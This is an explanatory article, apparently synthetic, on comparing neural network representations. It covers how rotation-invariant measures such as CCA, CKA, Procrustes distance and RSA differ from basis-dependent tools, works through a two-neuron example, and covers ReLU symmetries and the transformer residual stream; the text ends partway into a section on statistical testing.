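# Choosing rotation-invariant or basis-dependent tools for comparing and reading neural network representations

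## Activations, coordinates and rotations

An artificial neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, with one number for each neuron in the layer. Researchers call this list the layer's representation of the input, and they study representations for two main reasons. One is to compare them, for example to see whether two networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar representations, or how much a layer's representation changed with further training. The other is to read them, which means finding out what information a layer holds and what the rest of the network does with it.

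Comparing and reading representations both involve a choice of coordinates. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, a list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and different axes describe the same points with different numbers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), Procrustes distance and cosine similarity all score how alike activations are, and rotating the axes doesn't change their scores. Other tools only make sense on the network's original axes, such as pairing up the neurons of two networks, or fixing one neuron to a constant and measuring how the output changes (ablation). Anyone who picks one of these tools is also deciding, knowingly or not, which changes of coordinates should leave the answer unchanged.

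### The activation matrix

Nearly all of these tools start from the activation matrix, X. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write it with one row for each input, holding the whole layer's response, and one column for each neuron, holding its values across all the inputs. The neurons also define a set of axes, called the native basis. Only neuron 1's value changes along the first axis, only neuron 2's along the second, and so on.

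A layer of two neurons receives four inputs, a to d. Across these inputs, neuron 1 has the values x1 = (2, 0, −2, 0) and neuron 2 has the values x2 = (0, 1, 0, −1). Plotted with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis, the inputs form a diamond twice as wide as it is high. The table below adds two altered versions of these values. The first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so its columns are (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x2 − x1)/√2. The second halves neuron 1's values and leaves neuron 2's unchanged.

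| Input | Original (x1, x2) | Rotated by 45 degrees | Neuron 1 halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| c | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (−1, 0) |
| d | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

In the original coordinates, a and c are 4 apart, b and d are 2 apart, and every neighbouring pair is √5, or about 2.24, apart. The rotation keeps all six distances. For example, the rotated coordinates of a and b differ by 0.71 and −2.12, so their squared distance is still 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. But each column no longer corresponds to a single neuron. Neuron 1 distinguished a from c and was zero for b and d, whereas each rotated coordinate mixes the two neurons in equal parts and is nonzero for all four inputs. The rotation also changes the correlation between the columns from zero to −0.6.

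Halving neuron 1's activations instead changes distances while each column still belongs to one neuron. Now a and c are only 2 apart, the same as b and d, so the diamond has become a square.

### Families of transformations

Mathematicians sort such changes of coordinates into groups. From narrowest to widest, the groups that matter most here are these:

| Transformation | Effect on X | What it preserves |
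|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | Distances, angles and the contents of each column |
| Rotation | X becomes XR, where RᵀR = I | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | X becomes cXR, with one positive number c for the whole table | Angles, and the ratio of any two distances |
| Invertible linear transformation | X becomes XM, for any reversible M | The set of weighted sums that one can form from the columns |

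Rotation here includes reflections, so a permutation of the axes is a special case. For example, swapping two axes is a reflection across the diagonal between them. Translation, which adds a constant to each column, also preserves distances, and many methods remove it first by subtracting each column's mean.

Scaling each neuron by its own factor falls outside this sequence. Such scalings are invertible linear transformations, but they neither include all rotations nor are all rotations themselves. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotations and these scalings together generate every invertible linear transformation. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any invertible matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. A measure that ignores both rotation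 and the scale of each neuron therefore ignores every invertible linear transformation.

### Invariant and equivariant

A quantity is invariant under a group of transformations if none of them changes its value. For a similarity score m, Klabunde and colleagues require that m(X, Y) stay the same even when X and Y undergo different transformations from the group. This matters because two separately trained networks can't be expected to share an ordering of neurons, let alone a set of axes.

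A quantity is equivariant if it changes in a matching way when the data is transformed. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) state the conditions for invariance and equivariance using a function σ and a transformation g. Invariance means σ(gZ) = σ(Z), and equivariance means σ(gZ) = ρ(g)σ(Z), where ρ(g) is the corresponding transformation of the output.

In the diamond, neuron 1 has a variance of 2 and neuron 2 a variance of 0.5. After the rotation, both coordinates have a variance of 1.25. The total variance is invariant, since it is 2.5 before and after. The direction in which the data vary most is equivariant. It runs along neuron 1's axis, which becomes (1, −1)/√2 in the new coordinates but is still the same line through the same points. The first coordinate's share of the variance is neither invariant nor equivariant, since it falls from 80% to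 50%.

A measure can go wrong by ignoring too many differences between representations or too few. According to Klabunde and colleagues, it should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which one regards the representations as equivalent. The choice of measure therefore depends on what one regards as equivalent, and one natural way to decide is to look at the network's own arithmetic.

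### Why a linear layer can absorb any invertible change

Most layers begin by computing weighted sums of the activations they receive. If X is the matrix of activations and W is the matrix of weights, the sums are XW. Replacing X with XM, for any invertible matrix M, and W with M⁻¹W leaves the sums unchanged, because (XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW. The rest of the network then computes the same values as before.

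Suppose one unit in the next layer adds the two neurons in the example, using weights (1, 1). Its sums for the four inputs are 2, 1, −2 and −1. The weights (√2, 0) give the same sums on the rotated axes, and the weights (2, 1) give them when neuron 1 is halved. After the rotation, the unit depends on a single coordinate instead of two, although its computation is unchanged.

In a network made only of linear layers, the hidden axes are arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with the case of two linear layers. Rotating the hidden activations and undoing the rotation in the second layer leaves the outputs unchanged, so a hidden neuron could represent any direction.

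### Why a ReLU layer cannot absorb a rotation

Practical networks put a nonlinear function between the linear steps. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is elementwise, meaning that it acts on each coordinate separately. We can apply a ReLU to the four inputs of the example, with and without rotating them first, and compare the outputs.

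| Input | ReLU alone | Rotation, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| c | (0, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| d | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Rotation and the ReLU do not commute, meaning that their order affects the result. For input a, applying the ReLU first and then rotating gives (1.41, −1.41), while the last column of the table, which applies the ReLU after the rotation, has (1.41, 0). The results differ because a has a negative coordinate only on the rotated axes, and the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero when applied after the rotation.

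A later linear layer cannot repair this, whatever its weights. In the last column, b's entry is half the sum of a's and c's. Any linear map preserves that relation, so a map that sends a back to (2, 0) and c back to (0, 0) must send b to (1, 0), but b's original value was (0, 1). Adding a constant does not help, because d must go from (0, 0) to (0, 0), so the constant must be zero. The rotated layer does, however, distinguish c from d, which the original layer did not.

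Permuting coordinates or scaling them by positive factors before the ReLU has the same effect as doing so after it. For example, the ReLU of half a number is half the ReLU of that number. This doesn't hold for negative factors. Multiplying 2 by −1 before the ReLU gives 0, while multiplying by −1 after it gives −2.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved which invertible matrices, applied before an activation function, have the same effect as some invertible matrix applied after it. For the ReLU, these are exactly the permutations combined with positive scalings of individual neurons. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, they are only the permutations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) states the same for GELU, a smooth relative of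 the ReLU that many language models use. Godfrey and colleagues also showed that the ReLU's group of matrices determines the native axes. If every matrix in the group maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, each ray must lie along a single neuron's axis.

An activation function ties a layer to its axes by acting on each coordinate separately. Nonlinearity alone would not do this, since Zhao and colleagues describe activation functions that multiply the whole vector by a factor depending only on its length, and these commute with every rotation. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed activation functions that act along axes other than the neurons' own, and the trained networks' activations clustered around those axes.

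The position of the rotation relative to the ReLU also matters. The next linear layer can absorb a rotation inserted between the ReLU and that layer, by the argument in the previous section. But no choice of incoming weights would make the ReLU itself output the rotated values, since some of them are negative.

### Privileged bases in a transformer

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes the coordinate axes different from other directions. This difference makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with the axes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, but it doesn't guarantee that alignment. The term now also covers axes that the training procedure singles out.

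Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both kinds of layer. They keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs. Each block takes its input from the residual stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. The MLP neurons lie between the two linear maps of a feed-forward block. These neurons have elementwise nonlinearities, so by the argument above they have a privileged basis. The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own, so there is much less reason to treat its individual coordinates as special.

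Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem in *SliceGPT*. A transformer's outputs stay exactly the same if we apply any one rotation to the table of input word vectors and to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, along with that matrix's constant terms, and apply the inverse rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream, including the last one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation need not commute with the nonlinearity, because the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity acts and the writing matrix restores it afterwards.

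Normalisation is why the theorem covers rotations but not every invertible transformation. Before each block, a transformer rescales the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation preserves but stretching one axis changes. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. Input a is (2, 0), with an average of 1, so the subtraction gives (1, −1), which the rotation takes to (0, −1.41). Rotating first gives (1.41, −1.41), which already averages zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. The dependence is slight because it concerns only the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues remove it by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

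The architecture gives residual-stream coordinates almost no special role, but a few coordinates in trained models have extreme values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, causes these extreme values.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers hope to find features along an axis. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or of French in a text, but there is no generally agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use the last, which is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features.

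Superposition is one explanation for such neurons. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For instance, three features on a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart, and a readout along one direction then picks up minus half the value of each of the other features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires, in addition to overlap, that a single decoder of some specified type can read back each feature to within a stated tolerance.

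The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and the diamond shows why. If neuron 1 represents one feature and neuron 2 another, both coordinates respond to both features after the 45-degree rotation, so both are polysemantic. But the two features are still at right angles, and undoing the rotation would recover them perfectly. This is impossible in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. For example, no rotation can give each of three features on a plane its own axis.

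### Candidates for an answer

The absorption argument seems to favour the widest group. If new weights in the next layer can undo M, a comparison should treat X and XM as the same, and Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 for measures with that invariance. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training can proceed differently on X and XM. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, and stretching the activations changes which directions those are, but rotating them does not. When the initial weights are random with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. On this view, the right group is rotation with uniform scaling.

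That argument concerns how the next layer learns from the activations. A ReLU layer's own symmetries are different and only partly overlap with the rotations. If we halve the weights coming into neuron 1 and double those going out, the network computes exactly the same function, but the distance between a and b after the ReLU falls from 2.24 to 1.41. A measure based on distances therefore changes even though the function doesn't. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) rescale neurons, duplicate them, and add new ones whose effects on the output cancel. They show that with these changes, two ReLU networks with identical outputs for every possible input can have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs.

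## What CCA, CKA, RSA and Procrustes each ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to the wider of these two groups, all invertible linear transformations. CKA, Procrustes distance and some forms of representational similarity analysis (RSA) are invariant to the narrower one, rotation with uniform scaling. In the formulas below, X and Y hold two layers' activations for the same n inputs. X has p₁ neurons and Y has p₂, with p₁ ≤ p₂. Every column has a mean of zero, as in the two-neuron example.

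### Canonical correlation analysis

Take any weighted sum of X's columns and any weighted sum of Y's columns. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation between two such sums that any choice of weights can reach. The second, ρ₂, is the highest that remains when the new sums must be uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until X has no columns' worth of variation left. The usual score is the average:

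mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … ) / p₁

Some researchers average the squared canonical correlations instead. Neither version requires a search over weights. Whitening each layer replaces X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X.

In the example, whitening turns neuron 1's values into (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) and neuron 2's into (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71). Halving neuron 1's values before whitening gives the same result, so both canonical correlations between X and its rescaled version are 1.

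CCA finds the same best correlation for X and XM whenever M is invertible. Every column of XM is a weighted sum of X's columns, and because M is invertible, every column of X is also a weighted sum of XM's columns. CCA therefore searches the same set of weighted sums in both cases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirms this numerically on networks whose channels have each been multiplied by a separate factor. The raw canonical correlations stayed at 1 up to rounding error, even with dead units in the layer.

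CCA depends only on which patterns across the inputs a layer can produce, not on how strongly it produces them. A pattern with a thousandth of the layer's variance counts as much as one with most of it. If the weak patterns are noise, they lower the average canonical correlation, which two variants of CCA are designed to prevent.

### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

*SVCCA* (Raghu et al., 2017) applies a singular value decomposition to each layer before running CCA, keeping only the leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced layers. Rotating a layer's activations rotates its leading directions in the same way, so the activations' components along those directions stay the same and the score doesn't change.

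Stretching a layer can change which patterns SVCCA keeps. Suppose we make two copies of the example layer, multiplying neuron 2 by 0.01 in the first and neuron 1 by 0.01 in the second. CCA still gives 1. SVCCA gives 0, because it keeps only neuron 1 from the first copy and only neuron 2 from the second, and the two are uncorrelated. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear transformations only when the retained subspace stays the same. Within that subspace, SVCCA discards scale just as CCA does, which is why *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* describes it as nearly ignoring the uneven scaling that affects CKA.

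Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed a weighted average in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). They found that the plain mean underestimated shared structure as noise increased, whereas their weighted mean remained largely robust. Write hᵢ for the weighted sum of X's columns that achieves ρᵢ, scaled to a fixed length, and xⱼ for the values of neuron j. Projection-weighted CCA is

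Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

The correlations ρᵢ are invariant, but the weights αᵢ are not, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over individual neurons. Comparing the example layer X with a layer Y whose two neurons have the values (1, 2, −1, −2) and (1, −1, 1, −1) shows the effect. The first neuron of Y is half of X's neuron 1 plus twice its neuron 2, so ρ₁ = 1. The second is uncorrelated with both neurons of X, so ρ₂ = 0 and the score is the first pattern's share of the total weight. Up to a common factor, the patterns are h₁ = (1, 2, −1, −2) and h₂ = (−2, 1, 2, −1). On the native axes, their weights are 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 2 = 10, which gives a score of 0.44. After the 45-degree rotation, the weights are 5.66 + 0 = 5.66 and 4.24 + 7.07 = 11.31, and the score drops to 0.33.

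Squaring the dot products instead of taking their absolute values would remove the problem. The weights would be 32 and 68 on either set of axes, because a sum of squared coordinates is a squared length. Kornblith and colleagues show that if one also squares the correlations, the result equals the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

In their table of invariances, Klabunde and colleagues correctly mark projection-weighted CCA as changing under rotation. They also mark it as changing when neurons are reordered, but this conflicts with their own formula, where reordering neurons only reorders the terms of a sum.

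### Linear CKA as CCA weighted by variance

CKA starts from pairs of inputs. One computes XXᵀ, an n-by-n table of dot products between every two inputs' activations, and does the same for Y. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It also has a form that uses the neurons:

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two forms are equal because multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding the products gives the same number as summing the squared dot products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y.

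Rotation leaves the table of dot products unchanged, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same factor, which CKA's denominator cancels. A general matrix M gives XMMᵀXᵀ, where MMᵀ doesn't cancel, so the score can change. If Y is X with neuron 1 halved, YᵀX has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 8 and 2, and YᵀY has 2 and 2. The CKA score is then (16 + 4)/(√68 × √8), or about 0.86.

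Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another kernel, a function that scores how alike two inputs are. The common RBF kernel depends only on the distance between them, so rotation doesn't change it either. Uniform scaling does change it, unless the kernel's width is set relative to the data, for example as a fraction of the median distance.

Singular vectors make the relation to CCA explicit. Let u₁, u₂, … be the left singular vectors of X: unit-length patterns across the inputs, at right angles to each other, in order of how much variance they carry. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the corresponding squared singular values, which are proportional to those variances. Let v and μ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues' formulas then become

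mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p₁

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between X's patterns and Y's, but CCA weights every pair equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of the two patterns' variances. Linear regression lies between them because it weights each pair only by the variance of X's pattern. The share of X's variance that Y explains is Σᵢⱼ λᵢ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / Σλᵢ. Regression therefore ignores any invertible linear change of Y, but for X it ignores only rotations and uniform scalings.

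### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the activations directly, after rotating one layer to fit the other as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q. Squaring and expanding gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the trace of XᵀYQ (the sum of its diagonal entries), and only the trace depends on Q. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the trace equals that of SZ, where Z = VᵀQU is itself a rotation. No entry of a rotation matrix can exceed 1, so the best choice makes Z the identity matrix, and the trace becomes the sum of the singular values. That sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖XᵀY‖∗:

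squared Procrustes distance = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Rotating X first does not change the Procrustes distance, because ‖XR − YQ‖ = ‖X − YQRᵀ‖, and QRᵀ ranges over all rotations as Q does. The distance from X to its rotated version is therefore zero. With neuron 1 halved, the squared distance is 10 + 4 − 2 × 6 = 2. This value depends on the overall size of the activations, so analysts often scale each matrix to a norm of 1 first. The normalised squared distance is then 2 − 12/√40, or about 0.10, where the possible range is 0 to 2.

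Procrustes distance and CKA both weight strong directions more heavily, but a few dominant components influence CKA more because it squares the singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes uses them unsquared. In the comparison with the rescaled layer, the singular values are 4 and 2, so neuron 1 contributes two thirds of the Procrustes overlap but four fifths of the CKA numerator.

### Choosing the transformations oneself

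In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) let the analyst choose a group G of transformations to ignore, and define the distance between X and Y as the smallest ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G. If G contains only the permutations, neurons are matched one to one, and the distance between the example layer and its rotated version is 2.42. If G contains all the rotations, this is the Procrustes distance, which is 0 for the same pair.

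The result is a true distance if G is a group and every member of G preserves distances. It is zero only when some T in G turns Y into X exactly. It is symmetric because every T has an inverse in G, so aligning X to Y leaves the same error as aligning Y to X. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. If one transformation aligns Y to Z and another aligns Z to X, applying both is a permitted way to align Y to X, and its error is at most the sum of the two errors. The best alignment of Y to X has an error no larger than that.

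Invertible linear transformations don't preserve distances, so they can't serve as G directly. Minimising ‖X − YM‖ over all M is linear regression, and its score can change when the two networks swap roles. Williams and colleagues instead whiten both layers first and then allow only rotations. They prove that this reproduces CCA, with the angle between the two aligned matrices equal to the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. A parameter α sets how much to whiten, from full whitening at α = 0, which gives CCA, to none at α = 1, which gives Procrustes. For the layer with neuron 1 halved, the angle from the original is 0 degrees at α = 0, about 13 degrees at α = 0.5 and 18 degrees at α = 1.

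The triangle inequality matters when clustering many networks, because two networks that are both close to a third should be close to each other. Researchers had often used one minus the similarity as a distance, which doesn't guarantee the inequality. Williams and colleagues tested this distance at the Procrustes end of the scale and found that it violated the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions, and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks compared at their first layer. RSA with rank correlation violated it for 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs.

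The choice of which transformations to ignore also matters in convolutional networks, where a layer has one value for each channel at each position in the image. Most analyses flatten these values into one long vector and allow any rotation of it. They therefore treat a layer as identical to a copy whose image positions have been scrambled in the same way for every input. Williams and colleagues instead allow rotations only among the channels. This channel-wise distance also needs less data. It settled sooner than the flattened distance, which was still rising at 10,000 test images.

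### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience. For each layer, it builds a table of dissimilarities between every pair of inputs. It then compares two layers' tables, usually by taking the entries above the diagonal and computing Spearman's correlation, which uses only their ranks. Whether RSA ignores rotation depends on the dissimilarity measure used to build the tables.

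RSA with Euclidean distance ignores rotation. Rotation preserves every distance, so the distance table and anything computed from it stay the same. Uniform scaling changes the distances but not their ranks.

RSA in neuroscience originally used correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations. Computing the correlation involves subtracting from each row of X its mean across neurons. This removes the row's component along the direction in which all neurons are equal, as LayerNorm does, and a rotation generally moves a different component into that direction. The subtraction multiplies a row by P = I − 11ᵀ/p, where 1 is a column of p ones. A rotation R preserves the dot products between the centered rows only if RPRᵀ = P, which holds exactly when R maps the column of ones to itself or its negative. Permutations meet this condition, but most rotations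 do not.

Flipping the sign of neuron 2 in the example is a reflection, so it preserves all Euclidean distances, but it reverses the correlation between inputs a and b. Before the flip, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5) once we subtract their means, so their correlation is −1. After the flip, b is (0, −1), which becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the correlation is +1. Comparing the complete tables from before and after the flip gives an RSA score of −0.5 for a layer and its mirror image. The 45-degree rotation is worse, because it makes b's two coordinates equal, which leaves the correlation undefined. The effect is less extreme in layers with many neurons, because subtracting the mean removes only one direction among thousands, but the invariance is still only approximate.

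Published tables disagree on whether RSA is rotation-invariant. Klabunde and colleagues mark the original correlation-based version as not rotation-invariant, and note that the answer depends on the similarity function. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, mark RSA with Pearson correlation as rotation-invariant. That is right if Pearson correlation is used only to compare the two networks' similarity matrices, and wrong if it is also used to compute the entries of those matrices.

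Here are the scores for three altered versions of the example layer, each compared with the original. RSA uses Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation.

| Altered version | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Normalised squared Procrustes distance | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 halved | 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 deleted | 1 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 1 |

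The measures agree about the rotation but differ on most of the other changes. Deleting neuron 2 makes b and d indistinguishable, yet linear CKA falls by only 0.03, less than when neuron 1 is halved. Procrustes distance is larger for the deletion than for the halving. RSA stays the same after the deletion because b and d were already the closest pair and the order of the distances doesn't change. Four inputs give only six distances, several of them tied, so RSA's jumps between 0 and 1 are larger than they would be with real data. CCA is 1 throughout because, when the widths differ, it only measures whether the larger layer can reproduce the smaller one's patterns.

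Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that a comparison should ignore more than rotation. Suppose one network maps a flat sheet of inputs to a flat sheet of activations, and another rolls the same sheet up. Distances along the sheet are the same in both networks, but straight-line distances between points differ, so Procrustes distance and CCA would report the two as dissimilar. Their alternative, metric similarity analysis, uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of the activations' rates of change as the input moves along the sheet. It compares the networks' matrices JᵀJ, which don't change under a rotation Q because (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ. At each point, it finds the directions in which one network stretches the sheet most and least relative to the other, and subtracts the ratio of the least to the greatest stretch from 1. For a flat sheet with the two neurons as its coordinates, halving neuron 1 would give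 a distance of 0.5 at every point.

### The case against full linear invariance

Kornblith and colleagues' best-known objection to CCA is a theorem about wide layers. Suppose X and Y each contain the activations of p neurons on n inputs, with p at least n, and both have rank n, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Then any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations of its first argument gives X and Y the same score against any representation Z.

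The proof constructs the transformation by adding p − n rows to X, orthogonal to the existing rows, to make a square invertible matrix X′, and doing the same for Y to make Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′, so the first n rows give XA = Y. Applying A doesn't change the measure, so it can't distinguish X from Y.

Subtracting column means lowers the threshold by one. In the four-input example, every centred column lies in the same three-dimensional space, so any two layers of three neurons with linearly independent centred columns have a mean CCA of 1, even if one layer comes from a trained network and the other from a random one. Some convolutional networks do have layers wide enough for this problem, with more neurons than the whole training set has examples.

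The theorem stops applying with enough inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues also have objections that don't depend on width, including that the scale of a direction carries information. They found that networks trained from different random weights had similar largest principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Distances between inputs depend mostly on those components, so the distances were similar across networks too. Other researchers had already used such distances, for instance to transfer the style of one image to another. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that share only their strongest components as to two that share only their weakest.

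Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, were similar mainly along the directions of largest variance. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. CCA would give most of its weight to the other fifty or so dimensions.

### The layer-matching test

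These arguments can be tested on networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their initial weights. A layer in one network should resemble the corresponding layer in another more than any other layer in that network. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart, excluding the output layer. They repeated the test on the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four points in each of the 12 sublayers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

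| Measure | CIFAR-10 networks | Transformers, after LayerNorm | After channel scaling | After attention or MLP | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
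| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the measures that used more weighting found more of the counterparts. Mean squared CCA, which has no weights, found 10.6%. Linear regression, with weights from one side, found 45.4%, and linear CKA, with weights from both, found 99.3%. Normalisation also mattered, since the numerator of CKA alone found only 22.2%. Changing SVCCA's 99% threshold didn't help.

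Random guessing among nine layers would be right 11% of the time, so projection-weighted CCA did no better than chance and mean CCA did much worse. Width is a likely reason. If a layer's patterns were unrelated to those of a wider layer with p₂ neurons, their mean squared canonical correlation would still be about p₂/n, where n is the number of images. The first layers of these networks have 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 values, so with 50,000 training images this baseline is 0.33. For the 64-neuron layer it is about 0.001. An unrelated wide layer can therefore score higher than the true counterpart.

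The transformers' layers all had the same width and were compared on 75,804 word fragments, so this problem didn't arise. Every measure beat the chance rate of 8%, and CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. At the residual stream, linear CKA found 73.6% of the counterparts, mean squared CCA found 95.2%, and CKA with an RBF kernel found 98.1%. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore good evidence against using CCA on wide layers with too few inputs, but much weaker evidence that ignoring scale is a mistake in general.

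CCA could not detect one pattern in the transformers because it ignores scale. Its scores were the same before and after the step that multiplies each channel by a learned factor, as its invariance requires. After that step, CKA showed a regular alternation between attention and feed-forward sublayers, which was consistent across networks.

### Is training really indifferent to rotation?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotating activations, unlike stretching them, makes no difference to how the next layer learns. One step of gradient descent is enough to check this. The next layer computes XW from activations X and weights W, and the gradient of the loss with respect to W is XᵀG, where G is the gradient with respect to XW. If we replace X with XR and W with RᵀW, where R is a rotation, XW doesn't change, so neither does G, and the new gradient is RᵀXᵀG. The updated weights are therefore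 Rᵀ times the updated weights in the unrotated run, and the same relation holds at every later step.

For a general M, the matching weights are M⁻¹W, but the gradient is MᵀXᵀG. The runs stay matched only if Mᵀ = M⁻¹, so M must be a rotation. Rotations are exactly the group of transformations that Kornblith and colleagues want a similarity measure to ignore.

This argument assumes that the second run starts from RᵀW. In practice both runs start from random weights, so the conclusion holds on average only if RᵀW is as likely a starting point as W. This is true for independent Gaussian weights but not for independent uniform weights. With two uniform weights, the possible starting points fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. The argument also requires plain gradient descent. Many optimizers adjust the step size separately for each weight, so the two runs no longer correspond.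 This is one reason to suspect that the optimizer creates the extreme residual-stream coordinates.

A more serious limitation is that the argument treats X as given, so it doesn't cover the symmetries of a ReLU layer that produces X, which are permutations and positive scalings of neurons. For such a layer, CKA and Procrustes distance can understate or overstate similarity. Halving neuron 1 and doubling its outgoing weights lowers CKA to 0.86, although the network's function is unchanged. CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1, even though no ReLU could output the rotated ones.

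Klabunde and colleagues describe Godfrey and colleagues' versions of CKA and Procrustes distance, which ignore exactly the ReLU's symmetries. These versions are suited to studying what the ReLU layer itself computes, and the standard ones to studying what a linear readout could learn from the layer's activations.

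## Where rotation-invariant measures mislead

A similarity score can mislead for three reasons. Its invariances may not fit the question, so that it doesn't reflect a difference that matters or is affected by one that doesn't. Its weighting may let a few directions or inputs dominate the result. And if there are too few inputs, the score may be high for layers that have nothing in common, which is the only one of the three problems that more data helps with.

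### Testing the measures against accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to others. They tested projection-weighted CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, a transformer language model trained to fill in missing words.

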